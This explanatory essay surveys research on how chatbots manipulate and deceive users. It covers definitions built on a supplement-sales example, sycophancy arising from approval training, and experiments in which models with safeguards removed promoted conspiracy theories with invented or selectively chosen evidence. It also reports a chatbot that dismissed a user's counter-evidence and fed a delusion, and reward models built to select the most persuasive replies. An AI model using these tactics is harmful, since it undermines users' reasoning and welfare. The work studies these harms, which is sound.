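# How conversational AI can manipulate what people believe

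## What manipulation is, and what makes a user vulnerable to it

A conversational agent, or chatbot, is software that holds a dialogue in ordinary language. People use chatbots for information, advice and, with products sold as AI companions, friendship or romance. A chatbot can also change a person's mind, and researchers and regulators worry that it will do so through manipulation, which roughly means bypassing the person's reasoning.

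Much hangs on that "roughly", so it helps to have a case in view. A woman who sleeps badly asks the chatbot on a shop's website which of two supplements to buy. One sends people to sleep quickly but can leave them groggy the next morning. The other takes longer to work and carries less risk of grogginess. The seller earns more on the fast supplement and has told the chatbot, in instructions that the customer cannot see, to push it. (The pair resembles one that Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, invented for experiments at Google DeepMind.)

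### Five ways to sell a supplement

The chatbot could follow its instructions honestly by telling her that the shop would like to sell her the fast supplement, giving the evidence that it works sooner, mentioning the grogginess, and letting her weigh the two. This is rational persuasion, and it succeeds only if she still finds the evidence convincing after examining it herself.

Now suppose she has mentioned in passing that she has a job interview in the morning. The chatbot keeps bringing up how she will look and sound after another bad night, and when she asks about side effects, it answers in half a sentence and returns to the interview. Even if everything it says is true, this is manipulation by the definition Akbulut and colleagues use, because it works by circumventing or weakening her capacity to reason.

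If the chatbot tells her that the fast supplement has no side effects, it deceives her. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, and most writers on the subject treat it as a special case of manipulation. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a functional definition of deception that can include true statements and strategic omissions. For example, if she asks about side effects and the chatbot answers, truthfully, that most customers reorder, she may be left believing that there are none.

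Coercion takes away her options without interfering with her reasoning. If the chatbot will not release a medicine she has already paid for until she adds the fast supplement to the order, she can see exactly what is happening, but giving in may still be her best option.

A nudge changes the setting in which she chooses. The shop might list the fast supplement first, or put it in her basket by default. Philosophers have not agreed on whether nudges manipulate. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) judges a nudge by whether it is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or corrects one. By that test, a nutrition label is not manipulative, but a cafeteria that puts the healthy food at eye level plausibly is. Defenders of nudging answer that something has to come first on any list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*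 (2018, revised 2026) has a good reply, which is that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not entitle one of them to bump a rival out of the door.

The word "persuasion" causes some confusion because researchers define it differently. Susser and colleagues use it only for rational persuasion, while Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, use it for both rational persuasion and manipulation. The broader definition suits experiments better because a chatbot told to change someone's opinion will probably use both.

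### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how she decides. An influence is covert if she is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. This covertness explains why people who later find out they were manipulated feel played. It also distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open.

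But a good deal of manipulation also happens in the open. Guilt trips and nagging work on people who can see what the other person is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts at concealment, but that explanation seems strained for a teenager nagging a parent for a phone. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, adds the case of Zaire, who works in online marketing and knows how targeted advertising operates. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She tries to ignore them but still starts to doubt her lack of interest in children. Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, a victim who sees through it is no longer being manipulated, which shifts the job of preventing manipulation from the manipulator to the victim.

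Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether his method shows her any reasons she may have to do so. He may still care about her welfare. For example, a parent may know that a small child has every reason to wear a coat, but use whatever gets the coat on, whether or not it helps the child see those reasons. Klenk counts this as manipulation, though he thinks it is often permissible.

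In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not fit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. This definition fits the frightened customer well but the nagged parent poorly, since the parent may have no false belief or unfitting emotion. Noggle's 2025 revision therefore defines manipulation as inducing a mistake, and counts akrasia, acting against one's own better judgement, as a mistake. The parent makes this mistake by buying the phone while still thinking it a bad idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it remains to be seen whether all manipulative pressure works this way.

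All three accounts can count a chatbot as manipulative even when it says only true things. Suppose the shop's chatbot describes the quick onset, the happy reviews and the interview, but never mentions the grogginess. The accounts differ on what would keep this from being manipulation. If hiddenness is what matters, a prominent notice that the shop earns more on the fast supplement might turn the same words into open salesmanship. On Noggle's account, the fault lies in where the customer's attention has gone, so the notice helps only if it brings her attention back to the morning after. On Klenk's account, it depends on why the chatbot chose those facts. If it offers them because they sell, it acts manipulatively even when they are excellent reasons for her to buy.

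That last verdict looks too harsh, at least as a description of what happened to the customer, who now has good reasons and can examine them. Klenk can reply that the account covers only manipulative action and leaves open what makes the target a victim. Jones and Bergen suspect that there may be no clear dividing line when facts are used selectively.

A chatbot with no intention of its own is a harder case. In the original example, the seller supplies the intention, so there is a manipulator whether or not machines have minds. But the seller might have asked only for higher sales, and the system might have found by trial and error that talking about interviews increases them. Nobody would then have chosen the tactic. Susser and colleagues require intentional influence, and Noggle's 1996 definition refers to an attempt, so on a strict reading this is not manipulation under either account,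 although the customer is in the same position as in the original example. One response is to blame designers who took too little care to prevent manipulative tactics. Another is to call the influence only "manipulation-like".

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, prefers to define carelessness in terms of function. If a message's function is to produce a sale, and revealing reasons is no part of that function, the system manipulates, whether or not anyone intended it to. Klenk suggests checking for this by comparing what a system said with what it would have said if the aim had been to reveal reasons. For the shop's chatbot, one could compare its answers to the customer's question with and without the seller's instructions. Klenk admits that this account may make all generative AI manipulative by definition, in which case the word would not help distinguish acceptable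 systems from unacceptable ones.

Deception raises the same problem, because the usual definitions require an intention to mislead. Jones and Bergen count any inducement of false beliefs as deception, and reserve the term "strategic deception" for a system that can give true answers but gives misleading ones when its instructions or rewards favour them. This distinguishes a chatbot that conceals the grogginess to make a sale from one that has its facts wrong. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) instead calls a statement deceptive if it moves people away from what they would believe under "semi-ideal" conditions, which are better than their actual conditions but not perfect. Tarsney also argues for holding AI to stricter standards than people.

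How we define manipulation affects what we do about it. Someone who thinks concealment is the problem will favour labels and disclosures. Someone persuaded by Klenk will want to change what developers optimise the system for, and someone who accepts Noggle's view will study the user's errors. Akbulut and colleagues needed something they could measure, so they settled on a definition close to Noggle's and borrowed the phrase "faulty mental state" from his work.

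### Training on approval

Chatbots could manipulate users without anyone intending it, because of how developers train them. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict the next piece of text from hundreds of billions of words, some of which people wrote to persuade. People then write example answers and rank the model's outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. This rewards answers that human raters approve of, and Klenk points out that people have a questionable record of noticing manipulation. If raters even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the training rewards agreement whether or not it is accurate. The result can be sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. If the customer had started by saying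 she'd heard the fast supplement was better, a sycophantic chatbot might have told her she was right, with no seller involved. Jones and Bergen add that developers could reward persuasion directly, and that a system trained this way might find weaknesses in people's defences that no human persuader understands.

### Cognitive and epistemic vulnerability

A cognitive vulnerability is a feature of a person's thinking, memory or emotion that makes her judgement easier to distort. One example is the framing effect. A 90 per cent survival rate and a 10 per cent death rate are the same fact, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions some evidence that surgery appeals to more patients when doctors describe it the first way. Another is the tendency to follow other people's choices. If the chatbot says that most customers choose the fast supplement, she may lean towards it without knowing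 why they chose it. Most people have both of these vulnerabilities to some degree, but others are specific to one person at one time, such as dread of tomorrow's interview. Susser and colleagues argue that the traces people leave online reveal more and more of these.

A person is epistemically vulnerable when she is poorly placed to tell truth from falsehood. The customer may have no independent source, because everything she knows about either supplement comes from the shop. Or she may mistake the shop's chatbot for a neutral adviser. In both cases she can reason correctly and still buy the wrong supplement. People often accept what they are told once they judge the speaker credible. This is reasonable, since nobody could check everything, but it goes wrong when they misjudge the speaker. Different vulnerabilities need different remedies. A lesson about framing won't help someone whose only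 source is slanted, and a second source may not help much if she is too anxious to read it.

Law and research ethics have tended to define vulnerability by listing groups, such as children, older adults and people with psychiatric diagnoses. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that such lists are inadequate as the sole trigger for protection. The lists have no natural end, and their categories overlap, so it is unclear which rule applies to a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. They also treat vulnerability as fixed, although a person may become vulnerable within months, after a divorce or a lost job, and may be hard to fool about facts but very exposed to emotional attachment. Labelling people as vulnerable can also harm them, by stigmatising them and giving others a reason to overrule them.

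Xu and colleagues propose looking at vulnerability situations, which anyone can enter and leave. Such a situation combines the user's condition, the content of the conversation, how the relationship is developing, and how the product works, including whether it remembers past conversations and whether its owner profits from longer ones. The sleepless customer is not on any list of vulnerable people, but she is in a vulnerability situation when she talks, at two in the morning before an interview, to software that a seller has given instructions to.

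Xu and colleagues still treat membership of a vulnerable group as a reason to raise the baseline of protection. For children, the most important harm may be to their expectations of relationships, which form before they can question them. This harm may never show in anything a child types, in which case age is the only warning available. The researchers' approach seems a sensible compromise, though it is an ethical framework that has not yet been tested. It also carries a risk, because a system that can recognise that a user is frightened, exhausted or isolated has exactly the information a manipulator would want.

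### Harm, and how to measure it

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two ways in which manipulation can hurt someone. Process harm is the wrong done to her as a reasoner, and on their definition every manipulative attempt involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what she believes or does and the change is bad for her. If the chatbot plays on her fear and she buys the slow supplement anyway, there is only process harm. If she buys the fast one and drives to the interview half asleep, there may well be both. The EU's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes, and its ban on manipulative practices covers only those that cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

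*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), the framework on which Akbulut and colleagues build, holds that deception always carries a high level of process harm because it always bypasses a person's rational decision-making. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, disputes the more general step from manipulation to lost autonomy. It argues that a person can remain fully autonomous while being manipulated, so anyone who claims that manipulative technology erodes autonomy needs to provide evidence. If this is right, the number of manipulative messages can't be used as a measure of lost autonomy, though the chatbot may still have wronged the customer by trying to manipulate them.

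Each kind of harm has a matching measure. Propensity is how often a system produces manipulative behaviour, for instance the share of its replies that appeal to guilt or fear or create false urgency. Researchers can measure it from transcripts, but wording is an imperfect guide. In Klenk's example, "you promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. Efficacy is how far a system changes people's beliefs or actions, and measuring it requires human participants. It is only a loose proxy for outcome harm, because a change of mind may be harmless and may owe as much to good arguments as to manipulation. Neither measure can substitute for the other, because propensity did not consistently predict efficacy in the DeepMind experiments.

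Most of the evidence on efficacy comes from randomised experiments, which assign people by chance either to talk to the chatbot or to get something else. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the chatbot probably caused the difference. Researchers often report that difference in percentage points. If 40 per cent of the comparison group and 50 per cent of the chatbot group buy the fast supplement, the effect is 10 percentage points. An odds ratio divides the odds of buying in the chatbot group (50 to 50) by the odds in the comparison group (40 to 60), which gives 1.5 here; a ratio of 1 means no difference. The same result can therefore sound larger or smaller depending on the measure. In this example, the share of people who bought the supplement was a quarter higher in the chatbot group, not half higher as an odds ratio of 1.5 might suggest.

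## Theories of why conversation could get past people's judgement

Advertisements and propaganda mostly fail to change people's minds, so anyone who expects chatbots to manipulate users on a large scale has to explain why conversation would do better. Writers have offered several explanations. A chatbot can adjust what it says to one person's reactions. It can seem knowledgeable and well-meaning whether or not it is. It also tends to start from the user's own account of events, so there may be nobody in the conversation to object. These are mostly arguments so far, so it is worth asking what evidence would disprove each one.

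### A conversation as a control loop

Rosenberg (2023), in *The Manipulation Problem*, compares a persuasive chatbot to a thermostat, which measures the temperature of a house and turns the heat up or down until the house reaches a target temperature. In Rosenberg's comparison, the user takes the place of the house, and the target is whatever a company or government wants her to believe or do. The chatbot tries to influence her, senses how she reacts, adjusts its tactics and repeats the cycle.

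A chatbot can adjust its pitch to a person's replies, while a poster has to make the same pitch to everybody. Rosenberg likens social media campaigns to buckshot and conversational agents to "heat seeking missiles". In the example of the sleepless customer, the shop's chatbot first tells her that the fast supplement works quickly. She replies that she doesn't much like taking pills, so it brings up the reviews. She says they look fine, but she has an interview in the morning and can't have another bad night. The chatbot can then build its pitch around the interview.

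A text chatbot receives only what a user types. Rosenberg expects voice and video to add the user's tone, facial expressions and even pupil size. The company running the chatbot could also record across conversations whether facts, emotional appeals or appeals to the user's insecurities work best on them.

Human salespeople already read their customers and adapt, but Rosenberg argues that machines can detect facial movements and changes of complexion too slight for a person to notice. A machine that detects reactions better still needs a way to choose what to say. A thermostat works because we know which way a heater moves the temperature, and nobody has a comparable rule for talking to a worried stranger. Rosenberg answers that developers can train chatbots on sales tactics and psychology, and that DeepMind's program DeepNash learned to bluff human players in a strategy game. But a game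 has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn from its results. A shop's chatbot might learn from sales in a similar way. Learning what changes someone's politics would be much harder, because the system rarely gets data on whether it succeeded.

The loop also runs in both directions. The customer can ask about side effects, and she can't ask a poster anything.

Rosenberg's short position paper reports no experiment, but researchers could test its idea by giving one group a chatbot that adapts freely to its members' replies and another group equally good arguments chosen to suit someone else's replies. If both groups changed their minds equally, adaptation would not be what makes chatbots persuasive.

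### The checks people already make

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Speakers' interests often differ from their listeners', so someone who believed everything would be misled too often. The researchers compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street. We walk among strangers without hesitation, but we keep track of where they are going, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when somebody lurches towards us.

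Listeners check whether a speaker is competent and benevolent. You might trust an expert's opinion of a Japanese print, but less so if she is selling it. Listeners also compare what the speaker says with what they already believe. If the two conflict, they have to doubt the speaker or change their minds.

Some psychologists think that people believe first and check later. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE, and sometimes distracted them while they read that word. Distracted participants tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues object that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. If Sperber and colleagues are right,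 people are least guarded when little seems to be at stake. Research cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) similarly suggests that users know chatbots make things up but scrutinise them only when an error would have serious consequences.

The checks have weaknesses that a manipulator could exploit. Even trained people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour. Listeners also test a statement only against the few beliefs that come to mind as they interpret it, so a speaker can help her case by bringing favourable ones to mind. In one of the paper's examples, Barbara wants Andy to believe that their friend Steve has a girlfriend. She expects him to doubt a direct claim, so she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot, which lets Andy draw the conclusion himself. Barbara is being honest, but a manipulator can use a similar method, as the shop's chatbot does when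 it keeps bringing up the interview.

Hugo Mercier, one of the co-authors, has since argued that people are hard to fool. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) argues that well-adapted creatures shouldn't be strongly gullible, and that experimental evidence supports this. *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) argues that religious leaders, politicians and advertisers almost never shift public opinion much. Mercier told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. On this view, worries about manipulative chatbots overestimate how easily users are fooled.

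But most of these failures involved mass persuasion, and Mercier's theory has exceptions that fit a chatbot rather well. According to *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, people do accept messages that clash with their beliefs if the source has earned their trust or gives good arguments. A chatbot that has helped someone with her tax forms for a year has earned some trust, and it can answer her objections one at a time.

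A manipulator may not need to change anyone's convictions. Mercier points out that an advertisement can pay for itself by getting people to switch between nearly identical brands, which hardly makes them gullible. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* replies that people who respond to such minor cues are still open to manipulation. For example, a shop that wants one customer in fifty to switch supplements needs only this kind of minor influence.

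Mercier's view would be hard to defend if a chatbot with weak arguments, no track record and an obvious interest in the outcome could still persuade people about something that mattered to them. Independent judges would need to rate the arguments beforehand, because otherwise any argument that persuaded people could be called a good one.

Chatbots change adults' opinions in experiments. Drawing on earlier work, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) attributes this to chatbots clearly presenting large amounts of relevant evidence. This seems to fit Mercier's view that people respond to good arguments. But the same study found that people are not inherently less susceptible to a chatbot that misleads them than to one that informs them. Evidence can persuade people of something false even when all of the evidence is true.

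### Misleading someone with true facts

Suppose the customer starts out undecided about whether the fast supplement is better for her, so her odds are 1 to 1, a probability of 50 per cent. There are ten relevant facts, and they are independent, meaning roughly that none repeats what another has already shown. Each of the five facts that favour the fast supplement doubles the odds, and each of the five against it halves them.

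If the chatbot reports all ten facts, the doublings and halvings cancel out and she stays at 50 per cent. If it reports only the five favourable facts, all of them true, and she assumes they are a fair account of the evidence, she doubles her odds five times and ends up at 32 to 1, or about 97 per cent.

Now suppose she knows that there are ten facts and that the chatbot always reports every favourable one and nothing else. She can infer that the other five are unfavourable. She halves her odds five times and is back at 50 per cent, so the report should not change her belief. She could still learn from such a chatbot if it reported more favourable facts. If it reported eight, only two would be unfavourable, and her odds should rise to 64 to 1.

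She probably won't know how many facts there are, and she may only suspect that the chatbot is one-sided. To see how much suspicion matters, suppose there is a large stock of facts. Two-thirds of them favour the fast supplement if it is better, and one-third do if it isn't, so each favourable fact still doubles the odds. A fair chatbot picks five facts at random, while a one-sided chatbot can always find five favourable ones. The table gives her conclusion after hearing five favourable facts.

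| How likely she thought it that the chatbot was one-sided | Her odds afterwards | Probability that the fast supplement is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 32 to 1 | 97 per cent |
| 1 per cent | about 10 to 1 | 91 per cent |
| 10 per cent | about 2.1 to 1 | 68 per cent |
| 50 per cent | about 1.1 to 1 | 53 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 1 to 1 | 50 per cent |

Even a little suspicion has a large effect, because a fair chatbot would rarely pick five favourable facts in a row. It would do so about 13 per cent of the time if the fast supplement were better and 0.4 per cent of the time if it were not, whereas a one-sided chatbot would do so every time. Seeing five favourable facts out of five should therefore make her more suspicious than she was at first.

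The whole difference between 97 and 50 per cent comes from what the sleepless customer believes about the chatbot's goal. Checking each fact wouldn't help her, because they are all true. She needs to pay attention to why the speaker is saying them, which Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call motivational vigilance in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* Joan's customers can see that she is selling a print, but the sleepless customer can't see the seller's instructions. A label telling her that she is talking to an AI would leave her at 97 per cent, unless she already thought that AIs were one-sided. A notice that the shop earns more on the fast supplement would give her a reason to discount what she hears, though she would still have to guess by how much.

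Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, expects some self-correction, since people will trust language models less if made-up facts make them less reliable. The table suggests that even slight distrust would protect people, but it would also make them discount good evidence. A customer with a 10 per cent suspicion stops at 68 per cent even when the chatbot is fair and the evidence is as good as it sounds. One-sided chatbots therefore make honest ones less useful. Omissions are also harder to notice than made-up facts, and the customer may wake up groggy and never connect it with what the chatbot left out.

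A user's best defence is probably to ask the chatbot about the drawbacks of what it recommends. The chatbot must then tell her, dodge the question or lie. Conversation gives her this advantage over a leaflet only if she thinks to ask.

### Signs of trustworthiness that cost nothing

In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) proposes that chatbots may get past epistemic vigilance, the checks people use to decide whether to believe what they are told, even when nobody means to mislead. When a person explains something difficult fluently, she has usually thought about it. When she attends patiently to someone else's problem, she gives up time. Listeners can learn from these signs because they take thought or time to produce. A chatbot produces them with almost no effort, and it writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. Maynard calls them "honest non-signals" because the fluency and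 helpfulness are real but don't indicate what they would in a person. The wooden horse at Troy hid soldiers, whereas in Maynard's version nothing is hidden and people lower their guard because of the chatbot's visible qualities.

According to Maynard, we discount an advertisement because we know that anyone can call a product the best and we can see who profits. We are less likely to discount a chatbot's answer because it looks as though it took effort and the chatbot has no visible stake in whether we believe it. The company behind the chatbot may have one, however. Maynard sets deliberate manipulation aside, but a seller with a hidden goal would benefit from the same misplaced trust.

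Maynard adds that people may leave the checking itself to a chatbot, by asking it whether an argument is sound or a source is reliable. Sycophancy could also go unnoticed, since a chatbot whose agreement comes from training may not show the signs of scheming that give a human flatterer away. More speculatively, Maynard suggests that sophisticated users might be at greater risk because they use chatbots more, trust themselves to catch mistakes, and are good at finding reasons for what they have come to believe. He concedes that the extra practice might instead make them better judges.

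Maynard expects the hypothesized effect to weaken when users have been warned, face an important decision, know the subject, compare sources or get clear feedback about errors. The hypothesis therefore applies mainly to casual questions on unfamiliar subjects, which are still a lot of what people ask chatbots.

Mercier's 2017 review allows for an "adaptive lag", in which defences that worked in the past fail against something new. Maynard in effect claims that chatbots are such a case. How long the lag would last is unclear, because people learn much of their vigilance, as they did with advertising. Some users are already learning. Students in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) systematically tested the chatbot with questions meant to verify its answers. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of 192 people, found that users who had encountered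 made-up answers adjusted their trust to the context. But these people had errors to learn from, and it is much harder to notice when an answer is merely one-sided or flattering.

The largest relevant dataset comes from *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), which used a language model to classify 368,644 user replies from two public collections of real conversations. Each reply followed a chatbot's claim or recommendation that the user could check. In 28.7 per cent of replies, the user visibly asked for support or disputed the answer. The chatbots' answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority 31.9 per cent of the time, but included a web address only 1.33 per cent of the time. Users checked and challenged answers somewhat more often after such appeals, whereas we would expect fewer challenges if the appeals made people less wary. However, chatbots may simply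 give such answers more often when people ask about contentious things.

So users are still vigilant to some degree. It is unclear whether 28.7 per cent is low, because there is no comparable figure for conversations with people, some users will have checked elsewhere without saying so, and nobody knows how many of the answers deserved a challenge.

A proper test would have to separate two ways vigilance can fail. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) takes the distinction from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. A person may be poor at telling reliable answers from unreliable ones, or she may accept answers too readily in general. An AI's warm manner might make her accept more answers of both kinds, while its uniform fluency might make them harder to tell apart. To separate these effects, researchers would need to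 mix correct and incorrect answers and see which ones people accept.

Maynard's hypothesis would look wrong if people gave chatbot text no more credit than equally fluent and accurate human text, and spotted flattery as readily from a machine as from a person. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people, in which a chatbot weakened false beliefs whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human. This result seems relevant but doesn't settle the matter, because Mercier could say that the arguments persuaded people, while Maynard could say that people gave a machine the trust they would give a person, as the hypothesis predicts.

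### Building a false belief together

In the cases so far, the chatbot introduces the idea, but users may also bring a false idea to the conversation themselves. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025), published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026, focuses mostly on this case.

Osler starts from distributed cognition, the view that thinking often extends to objects and people outside the head. The standard example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook instead of memory to find a museum. Osler imagines Otto using a chatbot in place of the notebook. When he asks it for his favourite places in New York, its answer includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" that does not exist. Otto then searches Manhattan for a place he now thinks he remembers. He can't easily check the chatbot against his memory, because the chatbot is part of how he remembers.

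The other main example is the real case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a Sith assassin, a kind of villain from *Star Wars*, and he had spent weeks discussing his plan with "Sarai", his companion on the Replika app. Sarai told him that he was well trained and that the plan was viable. Osler argues that the chatbot helped him record and develop his plan, as a journal might have, but also responded like another person who agreed with him. That second role matters because we use other people to check what is real. Someone who hears a ringing noise, for example, may ask her partner whether he hears it too. A chatbot can answer such a question reassuringly without being able to hear anything.

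Sycophancy explains some of this agreement, but Osler points out that even a chatbot that wasn't sycophantic would know little about a user's life beyond what she tells it. When Osler asked Claude how to recover a huge inheritance that a mother was hiding in a Swiss vault, it took the story as true and offered advice. Most people who ask for help with a family dispute are presumably telling something like the truth, and a chatbot that questioned every story would be of little use to them.

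Cults and conspiracy groups also confirm people's false beliefs. Osler replies that it takes effort to find such a group, while a chatbot is always available and agreeable from the start. Companies could make their chatbots less sycophantic and have them check more facts, but a chatbot can't look up who was in the wrong in a break-up. Osler also doubts that companies will try very hard, because they profit from engagement. Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* reports an example Osler gives from August 2025, when users complained that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic and OpenAI said it would make the chatbot "warmer and friendlier".

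The Chail case is weak evidence that Sarai caused his actions. Doctors judged that he was psychotic, and he might have gone to Windsor even if he had never talked to Sarai. Osler notes that people with delusions often don't act on them and suggests that Sarai's agreement may be why Chail acted on his, but calls this speculative.

There is also some evidence that chatbots do more than follow the user's lead. In one case in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a user discussing AI sentience with a chatbot brought it articles and other people's accounts as counter-evidence. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. If it had simply accepted the user's version of reality, it would have accepted the user's doubts too.

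No experiment could refute the philosophical claim that a delusion can be spread across a person and a machine, but Osler thinks the practical worries do not depend on it. The claim that a conversational partner makes a false belief feel more real is easier to test. Researchers could take people with a mild, doubtful belief about their own lives, such as that a colleague dislikes them, and have some write about it in a diary while others discuss it with a companion chatbot. If the chatbot group came away no surer of the belief than the diary group, Osler would be wrong about what the companion adds.

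## Experiments on how far chatbots change adults' beliefs

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that discussing a conspiracy theory with GPT-4 lastingly reduced people's belief in it. This was encouraging because it suggested that evidence can change such beliefs. But chatbots might also be able to use the same persuasive ability to make people believe conspiracy theories.

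### For and against a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. (An earlier version was titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.) Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each of them a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. Conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

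The table shows how many points average belief moved on the 100-point scale. The last three rows come from a single experiment that compared newer models.

| Chatbot | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False share of its claims for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5 per cent |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8 per cent |
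| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7 per cent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6 per cent |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1 per cent |

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations. One participant started 49 per cent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and finished 99 per cent confident. However, large falls in belief were more common than large rises. In the experiment without safeguards, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

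Participants also liked the misleading chatbot better, rating its arguments as stronger and more informative. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after talking to it, compared with 0.37 points after talking to the debunking chatbot. This may be because participants had picked theories they already found half plausible, so the chatbot that promoted the theory was also agreeing with them.

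Afterwards, the researchers told these participants that the chatbot might have misled them, and gave them a second conversation in which another chatbot rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. The participant who had become 99 per cent sure about the aircraft ended at 10 per cent. This is encouraging, but the correction came within minutes, from a chatbot that had the whole transcript, and few people misled in ordinary life will get that. The correction was also a persuasive conversation, so its success is partly further evidence that chatbots can move people in either direction.

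Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracies but barely changed how well it debunked them. In about 15 per cent of conversations, the chatbot did not argue for the theory and often argued against it, which explains some of the drop. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of the standard model's effect, largely by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. Even without the accuracy instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complied with requests to promote a theory in only 21 per cent of conversations. It usually argued the opposite, so belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists this kind of misuse, although the other three newer models mostly complied.

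In the experiment with newer models, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Promotion had a much smaller effect. Even with Claude and Grok, it raised the share who would post in favour by only about 9 points, which could have been chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation.

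Participants who trusted AI were easier to sway in both directions. Frequent users of AI were harder to sway, and more educated people were slightly harder to sway. This is evidence against Maynard's suggestion that sophisticated users might be at greater risk, at least in conversations of this kind.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models in more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, people in the average condition moved 9.4 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

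The researchers studied what makes some chatbots more persuasive than others. Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Later training by the developer seemed to matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. Personalisation, which included giving the model a participant's own explanation of their views, added only 0.4 points on average, though researchers who have tested it in other ways disagree about how much it adds.

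Jones and Bergen had warned that developers could reward persuasion directly, and Hackenburg and colleagues tried a version of this. They trained a reward model on past conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of open models. It also made a small model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which suggests that persuasive AI may not stay limited to a few large companies.

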